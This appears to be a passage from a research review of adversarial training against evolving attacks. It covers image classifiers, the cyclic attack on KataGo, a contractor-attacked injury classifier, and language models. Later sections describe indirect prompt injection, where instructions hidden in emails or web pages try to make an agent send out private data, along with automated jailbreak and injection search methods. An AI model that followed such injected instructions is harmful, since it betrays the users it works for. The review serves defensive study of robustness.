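Because all adversarial versions of an image lie close to that image, a new network that agrees with the teacher around the new examples should also agree with it on the old ones. But the new network also learns to copy the teacher's mistakes, whereas stored examples come with correct labels.

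On CIFAR-10, AIR did slightly better than training on both attacks together. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard remedy for forgetting that penalises changes to weights important for earlier tasks, did much worse. In training on PGD and then FGSM, it raised PGD accuracy only from 17.14% to 24.44%, while FGSM accuracy fell to 45.18%. *Auto-ART* (2026) nevertheless proposes elastic weight consolidation as a safeguard in a future training scheme that would add attack types one by one.

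Zhou and Hua treat each attack as a training set and a test set, so it is unclear whether they reran old attacks against the updated network or reused stored examples. The first row of the table gives some reason to doubt that they reran them, since FGSM appears slightly more damaging than PGD, which is normally the stronger attack. The forgetting shows lost protection either way, because the network fails even if the examples are old, but AIR's success would mean less if the examples were reused. The sequences also contained no attacks unseen in training, and *SHIELD* (2025) questions whether AIR would cope with sequences longer than the two or three tasks it was tested on.

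A successor, *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025), uses a longer sequence of attacks. It gives each new attack its own router, a single layer that selects from a shared pool of experts. A separate network assigns each incoming image to a router. To train that network without storing old images, the method keeps only the mean and spread of the features for each attack. After training on seven attacks in turn on ImageNet, accuracy under each attack was between 60.7% and 64.1%, compared with 54.8% to 57.7% for a method that replays stored examples.

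The test images come from datasets generated for each attack, which is a weaker test than attacking the finished system. An attacker who knew about the routers could try to make the system choose the wrong router. The main comparison covers only attacks from the training sequence.

### Limiting how far an attack can move the outputs

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tried to prepare a network for attacks it had not yet met. They added a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's logits, written h(x):

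penalty = average over x of the maximum, over permitted x′, of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

The argument for the penalty compares two attacks. Suppose the loss changes by at most M for every unit that the logits move, and that on average the attacks can move the logits by at most d₁ and d₂. The loss under the first attack is then at most M·d₁ above the loss on unmodified images, and the loss under the second is at most M·d₂ below it. Hence

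loss under attack 1 − loss under attack 2 ≤ M · (d₁ + d₂)

When the defender estimates the distances from n images, the bound needs an extra term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

If the defender knows the second attack but not the first, they can directly reduce d₂ but not d₁. The theorem does not imply that d₁ will fall too. Whether it does depends on whether lower sensitivity to one kind of change comes with lower sensitivity to others in the network. The bound also limits only the gap between the losses. A network that gives the same output for every image has a penalty of zero but is useless, so training must also keep the ordinary loss low.

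Dai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with four attacks in sequence: a Euclidean attack, StAdv (which warps the image slightly), a per-pixel attack, and ReColor (which shifts the image's colours). They first trained the network on the Euclidean attack, then fine-tuned it for 10 passes through the data each time they introduced another. They ran all four attacks afresh against every version of the network, including attacks it had not yet trained on.

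The penalty helped with unseen attacks. A model trained on the Euclidean attack alone had 2.08% accuracy under StAdv without the penalty and 48.23% with it. The penalty also reduced forgetting. Fine-tuning on StAdv alone lowered accuracy under the Euclidean attack by 24 points without the penalty and by 8 with it.

Because the same four attacks ran at every stage, their results test directly whether each added attack improves protection. The next table gives union accuracy over all four:

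| Fine-tuning method | Euclidean only | StAdv added | Per-pixel added | ReColor added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 1.24% | 5.87% | 7.74% | 2.49% |
| One known attack per batch | 1.24% | 13.80% | 28.63% | 29.44% |
| Worst known attack per image | 1.24% | 12.36% | 34.83% | 36.02% |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 31.27% | 21.14% | 36.62% | 19.20% |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 31.27% | 15.29% | 35.52% | 34.92% |

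The two methods that returned to earlier attacks and used no penalty improved at every step, as the monotonicity claim predicts, but they started from almost zero accuracy. With the penalty, the network began at 31.27%. Adding StAdv under the second penalised method cut that by about half, even though this method also kept training on the Euclidean attack. This happened because accuracy under the per-pixel attack, which the network had not yet trained on, fell from 34.00% to 15.36%. A defender testing only the two known attacks would have measured a union accuracy of 55.83% and missed the drop.

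By the end, worst-attack fine-tuning without the penalty had a slightly higher union accuracy than either penalised method. The penalty didn't save time either. Including the initial training, the full sequence took about 27 hours with worst-attack fine-tuning, about the same with one attack per batch and the penalty, and about 16 hours with one attack per batch and no penalty. Fine-tuning did save time compared with worst-attack training from scratch, which took 61 hours and reached a union accuracy of 37.44%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch gave better results. Dai and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear which approach is better in general.

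### Learning from a few examples

A defender may have only a handful of examples of a new attack. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) allows ten per class, or 100 for CIFAR-10. It leaves the original classifier unchanged and adds a second network, which is first trained on a full set of PGD examples. For each new attack, it freezes most of this second network and adds new outputs to the last layer. A cat altered by the third attack and a cat altered by the fourth get different outputs, but both count as "cat" in the final answer.

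To prevent forgetting, the system stores one average feature vector for each class and attack and trains on these averages alongside the new examples. It also reserves room for future attacks during the first stage. A third, small network sets the relative weight of the original classifier and the defence for each image, which keeps accuracy on unmodified images high.

On ImageNet-100, the system was between 81.9% and 83.7% accurate on PGD and eight later attacks, all with a per-pixel limit. On CIFAR-10, the sequence was more varied, and average accuracy over all the attacks so far fell from 94.5% to 78.2% as it came to include attacks with limits on Euclidean or total change and attacks that alter only a few pixels. A version with unlimited examples and a separate defence model for each attack stayed at about 95%, so the decline seems to come more from the small number of examples and the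 shared network than from a conflict between the attacks.

All these attacks targeted the original classifier. Wang and colleagues assume that attackers know its architecture and training data but not that a defence exists, so they never attacked the updated system. The accuracies they report are therefore comparable to scores on replayed examples, which can be far higher than accuracy under a fresh attack.

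They also measured accuracy on four attacks that they kept out of training. After adaptation to four other attacks, the average rose from 71.9% to 77.0%. There were too few real attacks to continue for long, so they repeated the experiment with simulated ones:

| Simulated attacks learned | Average accuracy on the four unseen attacks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71.9% |
| 10 | 80.2% |
| 20 | 86.1% |
| 30 | 88.7% |
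| 40 | 88.8% |

Accuracy rose and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that a defence could last once it has adapted to a diverse enough set of attacks.

### General protection or similar attacks

The curve could mean that the system has learned something that protects it against attacks in general, or only that it has learned enough from the simulated attacks to resist one family, which includes all four test attacks. All four are gradient attacks with a per-pixel limit, like PGD, and Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to similarities among attacks with the same limit. Deciding between these explanations requires testing the updated defence on unseen attacks of a different kind.

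The experiments of Dai and colleagues meet both conditions. Some protection carries over between very different attacks. With the penalty, a network trained only on a Euclidean attack resisted warping on almost half of the images. But when they tested such a network against twelve types of attack, including artificial snow and a kaleidoscope pattern, the penalty raised average accuracy only from 44.25% to 48.92%. Union accuracy rose from 0.10% to 5.94%, so an attacker free to choose among the twelve would still succeed on about 94% of images.

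Malware detection gives similar evidence. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares PGD, which makes small changes to every pixel of an image representing a program, with MalGuise, which alters a few parts of the program itself. Detectors trained against MalGuise gained no robustness to fresh PGD attacks, and training against PGD did not consistently help against MalGuise. A larger PGD budget in training made no reliable difference.

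Differences between attacks in the same family can matter too. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes malware detectors trained against attackers that could modify a program in only a limited set of ways. The researchers then gave the attackers more techniques, a tenth of the full set at a time. Detectors trained against the paper's own learned attacker held up better than those trained against an alternative attacker, but both became less robust as the attackers gained techniques.

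This evidence favours the explanation that the tested attacks resemble one another. Once robustness to one family of attacks levels off, more examples from that family will add little, but the plateau does not predict how the model will fare against the next family. The drop in per-pixel accuracy after training on StAdv shows that adapting to one attack can make a model more vulnerable to another, unseen attack.

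## Repeated rounds against freshly trained attackers

Most of the image experiments used fixed attack procedures such as PGD. An attacker can instead study each new defence and train against it. Experiments on the board game Go and on language models simulate this by training a new attacker after each round of retraining. They test whether repeatedly collecting attacks and retraining on them eventually leaves few successful attacks to find.

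### The cyclic attack in Go

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment on KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move, and about 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

An earlier project had trained a small network to beat KataGo. This attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move and 72% at 10 million. The attacker is otherwise a weak player that human amateurs can beat.

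A Go player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which human players find easy, but it misjudges the danger until the ring can no longer be saved.

Robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in image recognition. An attacker can make only legal moves, and every game has an indisputable winner. Playing well against attackers also does not conflict in principle with playing well against other opponents, whereas protecting an image classifier against one kind of image change can rule out protecting it against another.

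### Nine rounds of retraining

Tseng and colleagues started with a KataGo network from June 2022 and the original attacker. Each round had two steps:

1. Train the defending network further, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Stop when its win rate against the attacker levels off.
2. Freeze the defending network and train the attacker further against it, giving the defender more visits as the attacker improves. Stop when the attacker wins most games at a chosen number of visits, or when it has used up its computing budget.

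KataGo learns from a sliding window of recent games. In this experiment the window was large enough to hold the games from every earlier round, so the procedure was a form of accumulated retraining. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, but they think it helped the defenders stay protected against earlier attackers.

With 256 visits of search, each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it trained on. With 16 or more visits, it could typically beat all the earlier attackers too. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, and it stayed vulnerable when it searched very little.

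Newly trained attackers did much better. Tseng and colleagues trained a ninth attacker against the final defender, and two more that had never played the intermediate defenders. The table compares their results with the original attacker's against the undefended network. A GPU-day is one day of computing on a V100 chip, and the totals include training any network the attacker started from.

| Attacker | Opponent | Attacker's training | Share of opponent's training | Games won by the attacker |
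|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Undefended network | 2,223 GPU-days | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| Ninth in the sequence | Final defender | 7,337 GPU-days | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| First separate attacker | Final defender | 1,401 GPU-days | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Second separate attacker | Final defender | 2,434 GPU-days | 9% | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 |

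Retraining made the network harder to beat when it searched a lot. At 4,096 visits, the best attacker, with more than three times as much training, won 59% of games instead of 97%. The gain disappeared at lower levels of search. The first separate attacker was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit the undefended network.

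The final defender also became weaker at ordinary Go. It lost 66% of its games against the June 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits. In the lemmas' terms, retraining had damaged some of what the network previously got right.

All the attackers in the sequence used cyclic attacks, and so did the two separate attackers, although the first of those two started from a network that had not yet learned the method. The attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human, who can defeat every version by capturing the inner group. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the defending networks learned about one version did not carry over smoothly to the next. They also trained a Go network that was a vision transformer, and a cyclic attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The fault therefore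 does not seem to come from KataGo's convolutional design.

### When an attacker gets stuck

If retraining steadily used up the available attacks, each new attacker should have needed more training than the last to reach the same level. The costs of the nine rounds do not show this clearly:

| Round | Defender's training (GPU-days) | Attacker's training (GPU-days) | Most visits the attacker trained against |
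|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The first five rounds look encouraging for the defender. The attacker needed nearly twice as much training in round 2 as in round 1. The round 4 attacker trained for more than four times as long as the round 3 attacker and still missed the same target, although about 420 GPU-days of that training went on a schedule that was probably unnecessary. In round 5, the attacker trained for 862 GPU-days and got only as far as opponents with 32 visits. The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did especially badly against defenders that used 16 visits or more.

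The ninth attacker beat every defender in the sequence, even at high numbers of visits, including the ones that the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers had struggled with. The weaknesses it exploited were already present after rounds 5 and 8, when someone who stopped training could reasonably have concluded that few attacks remained. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier attackers got stuck refining the first approach that somewhat worked, much as a gradient search can settle in a local optimum.

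One pattern does fit the monotonicity claim. Any attacker from the sequence that could beat a given defender could also beat all the earlier defenders, as we would expect if each round removed weaknesses without adding any. However, each attacker started from the one before, so it may have kept what worked against the older defenders. The pattern also concerns only attacks, and the final defender's losses to the June 2022 network show that it had acquired other weaknesses.

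Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defenders took 282, a ratio of 18 to 1, so the bottleneck was finding new attacks rather than correcting known ones. Tseng and colleagues think that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on enough different attacks, which would require finding them with much less compute. They also suggest methods that keep a population of strategies, such as the neural-network versions of double oracle.

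### KataGo's added positions

KataGo's developer began a separate retraining programme in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the original cyclic attack. The developer later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped working.

Researchers then trained new cyclic attackers against successive versions of KataGo. The table gives the training each attacker received beyond that of its starting network.

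| KataGo version | Additional attacker training | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% |
| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 75% |

Between the last two versions, in February 2024, the developer added positions from two attacks on the December network. One was the cyclic attack in the table. The other, a new kind of attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, had won 91% of games at 512 visits. Afterward, the old cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the other attacker won none of 200 games. But the new cyclic attacker beat the May 2024 version in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

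New attackers won more often and took less compute to train as KataGo's store of adversarial training positions grew. This doesn't prove that KataGo became less robust. Tseng and colleagues think that the December 2023 attacker learned slowly because of an overlong training schedule and bad luck, and the attacker trained against the May 2024 version also beat the December version more often at 65,536 visits (35% against 27%). The attackers' training methods had improved, so the drop in compute partly reflects better searching. Even so, KataGo's very good results against replayed attacks were little help in predicting how well the next attack would do.

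*Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, says new attacks on the defended networks are harder to find than attacks on undefended KataGo, because they needed more training. The claim is true of the ninth attacker, the only one to do well against the final defender at high search. It is less clearly true at lower search, or of the attacker that needed just 293 extra GPU-days.

### People attacking a text classifier

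An early experiment on language models used people as attackers. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to filter a story-writing model's output, rejecting any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. An adversarial example was a continuation that contained an injury but that the classifier rated as safe.

Ziegler and colleagues collected adversarial examples in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote examples by hand; in the second, a language model paraphrased them; in the third, the contractors used a tool that suggested word substitutions. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the examples collected so far, removing an equal number of ordinary examples to keep the training set the same size. Any improvement therefore came from the adversarial examples themselves and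 not from having more data. In Nguyen and Sinha's test of a second attack on MNIST, an improvement could have come from either.

Each new classifier took longer to fool than the last. With the tool, the average time to find an adversarial example rose from 13 minutes for the first classifier to 26 minutes for the final one, and without it, from 20 minutes to 44. The final classifier also performed well on examples that had fooled its predecessors.

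Most examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so most of its remaining errors were old ones that retraining had not fixed. This is some of the best evidence that a real network can nearly meet the lemmas' requirement of making no new errors.

The story generator did not become less useful either, since human raters liked the filtered continuations about as much as unfiltered ones. All the classifiers, including the first, wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless passages because the threshold was very cautious.

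Redwood Research's September 2022 reassessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, calls the original announcement too positive, because adversarial training had not reduced failures on randomly chosen text. In the main test, each classifier missed only two or three of 2,447 passages with injuries, too few to detect a modest change in either direction. More worryingly, one researcher took only about 40 minutes with the tool to write a passage with a graphic injury that the final classifier scored as almost certainly safe.

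Redwood Research suspects that much of the improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise features common to the contractors' examples. The contractors often reused simple tactics, and most of their examples were borderline cases. If the team had retrained the classifier more often, those tactics would have stopped working sooner, and the contractors would have had to find new ones. The time needed to find an adversarial example may therefore have doubled for this kind of attack while other weaknesses stayed just as easy to exploit.

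### Hidden instructions for AI agents

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI system will read while working for someone else. The attacker hopes the system will follow these instructions instead of the user's request, for instance by sending out private information.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) covers one round of retraining. Automated attacks on an earlier Gemini model produced many thousands of successful injections. The researchers paired these with responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the injection, and included the pairs in Gemini 2.5's training data.

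Attack success on 1,799 replayed prompts fell from 92% for Gemini 2.0 to 18% for Gemini 2.5. The researchers then ran three search methods from scratch against Gemini 2.5. TAP and Actor-Critic generate injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search generates random-looking text.

| Task | Method | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
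| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success fell in all six comparisons, but by only 5 points for TAP on the calendar task. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may partly explain the small drop. The two models also differed in ways other than retraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The researchers had sometimes found that models better at following instructions were easier to attack, so retraining alone may have helped more than the table shows.

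The number of queries needed to find the best injection did not rise consistently from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5. TAP's count on the calendar task fell from 4,320 to 2,160, while Actor-Critic's count on the email task rose from 540 to 1,560. The researchers saw no loss of general usefulness. They also found that adding a written warning to the prompt cut TAP's success rate on the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%, a larger effect than retraining had.

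OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attacks. The attacker can test an injection in a simulator and read the browser agent's private reasoning before settling on a final version. OpenAI repeatedly trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed, and uses the same attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards. The post gives no success rates or costs for successive rounds, so readers can't tell whether successful attacks became rarer. OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

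### Attackers and defenders that train in turn

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran two rounds between a defending model and an attacking model that wrote prompts meant to obtain harmful answers. They stored the successful prompts and, in each round, retrained the original defending model on them instead of continuing from the latest version, to reduce forgetting. They also trained it on ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous, so that it would not learn to refuse too much.

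After two rounds, none of six known types of attack succeeded in the tests. One of them had succeeded 68.5% of the time against the original model. The learned attacker's results are more informative. The percentages are shares of 100 harmful goals for which at least one of eight attempts worked:

| Defender | Attacker before training on this defender | Attacker after training on this defender |
|---|---|---|
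| Original | 55% | 73% |
| After round 1 | 4% | 9% |
| After round 2 | 7% | Not tested |

Weaker attackers do not explain the large drop from 73% to 9%, because successive attackers succeeded on 39%, 57% and 60% of goals against a different model that was not involved in the retraining. But the final 7% comes from an attacker trained on the previous defender, so it is closer to a result from replaying old attacks than to one from a freshly trained attacker. It is also higher than the 4% at the same stage of the previous round, and a third attacker might have raised it further.

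Average performance on ordinary tasks barely changed, going from 56.2% to 56.3%, but results on individual tests varied more. Scores fell from 75.4% to 68.5% on a mathematics test and from 60.1% to 54.1% on an instruction-following test, while scores on a coding test and on detecting hate speech rose.

Longer runs can produce the opposite result. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a defender in turn for 12 rounds and repeated the experiment three times. Each round trained the defender on up to 64 successful attacks and up to 32 harmless requests that it should still answer. As described, the method does not keep attacks from earlier rounds.

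The attacker's median success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% over the first three updates to 40% over the last three. Its attacks also became more alike, and by the end the average difference between attacks with the same goal was 37–39% smaller than for the untrained attacker. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0 to 3.6 percentage points.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) had already reported this narrowing of attacks in similar experiments, and two recent remedies did not prevent it. They warn that it may limit a defender's robustness to unfamiliar attacks. As long as one approach keeps working, nothing pushes the attacker to try others, so the store of adversarial examples can grow in every round while adding few new kinds of attack.

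### Did attacks become rarer or costlier in every round?

The experiments measured different things, but they can be compared on whether new attackers did steadily worse or needed steadily more effort.

| Experiment | Rounds | Success of new attackers | Cost of a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tseng and colleagues, Go | 9 | Fell in some rounds, then recovered | Rose at first, then varied |
| KataGo's added positions | Continuous, with three tests | Rose | Fell |
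| Ziegler and colleagues | 3 | Not measured | Rose every time |
| Gemini | 1 | Fell | Mixed |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 | Fell in round 1, not tested after round 2 | Not measured |
| Tava | 12 | Rose | Not measured |

Only the injury classifier shows a steady trend toward greater robustness over several rounds, which is the direction the monotonicity claim predicts. Its comparison was also the fairest, because Ziegler and colleagues assigned each contractor a random classifier each day without saying which one it was. Every classifier therefore faced about the same effort from similar attackers.

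In the other multi-round experiments, the attacker's training changed along with the defender. Tava's attacker started untrained and received two updates for each defender update, so its rising success partly reflects how fast it was learning. In Go, the attackers stopped training at different levels, and some got stuck. A better test would train several attackers from the same starting point, with the same amount of compute, against every version of the defender. If their success fell with each version, luck or unequal training would be unlikely to explain the trend, although a new kind of attack might still break the trend.

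The strength of the attack used for retraining also matters. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalyses the adversarial training of text classifiers of different sizes, over 60 rounds for the smallest and 5 for the largest. The target was to cut a strong attack's success rate to 10% without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy. No version of any size reached this target when trained on a weaker attack that tries random changes, and more rounds did not make up for the important errors that attack failed to find.

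### Is a costlier attack progress?

Real attackers have limited time and money. If breaking a system takes a month instead of an hour, many will give up or choose another target, even if the system still has errors. OpenAI describes one goal of its retraining as making attacks take more time and money. The Gemini researchers add that this can push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect.

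The effort needed to fool a classifier can be measured even when failures are too rare to compare. The injury classifiers had only two or three misses in 2,447 passages, too few to distinguish them, but they differed in how long they took to fool. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues proposed measuring reliability by the difficulty of finding a new adversarial example.

Larger models may favor defenders. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, larger classifiers reached the 10% target with less defensive compute relative to their original training compute. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) suggests that if the trend with model size continues, attacking could eventually require more compute than defending.

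But for a model of fixed size, the same study found that attackers had the advantage. When the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute to keep a 2% success rate. If, for example, the attacker's compute had to grow with the square root of the defender's, a defender using 100 times as much would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. The defender's disadvantage was even greater against kinds of attack not used in training. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) similarly found that attacking larger language models took more compute, but that the models' resistance to attack did not increase proportionally.

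Tseng and colleagues define one kind of robustness as the least computing needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. Experiments can only give an upper bound on this minimum. Training a successful attacker shows that the computing used was enough, but nobody can try every training method to rule out a smaller amount. A better training method can therefore lower the bound, just as a better attack can lower measured robust accuracy.

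Another reason past attacks are a poor guide to how much compute future ones will need is that an attacker can improve suddenly. The original Go attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked even against deep search. A defender might have stopped testing just before that breakthrough.

The cost of finding an attack is also separate from the cost of using it. Human experts have learned to carry out several of the Go attacks themselves, without training a network. In the Gemini tests, a single injection had to work across many conversations, and the best one against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to find. If an attack costs C to find and works n times before the defender blocks it, each success costs about C/n, plus the small cost of using it.

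If an attack takes 1,000 hours to find and works 1,000 times, the attacker spends one hour of searching per success. If the defender notices the attack and retrains the model after 10 uses, that rises to 100 hours per success, even though the attack was no harder to find. Retraining can therefore protect people by shortening the time each attack stays useful, provided that the defender detects successful attacks quickly and the retrained model still resists the old ones.
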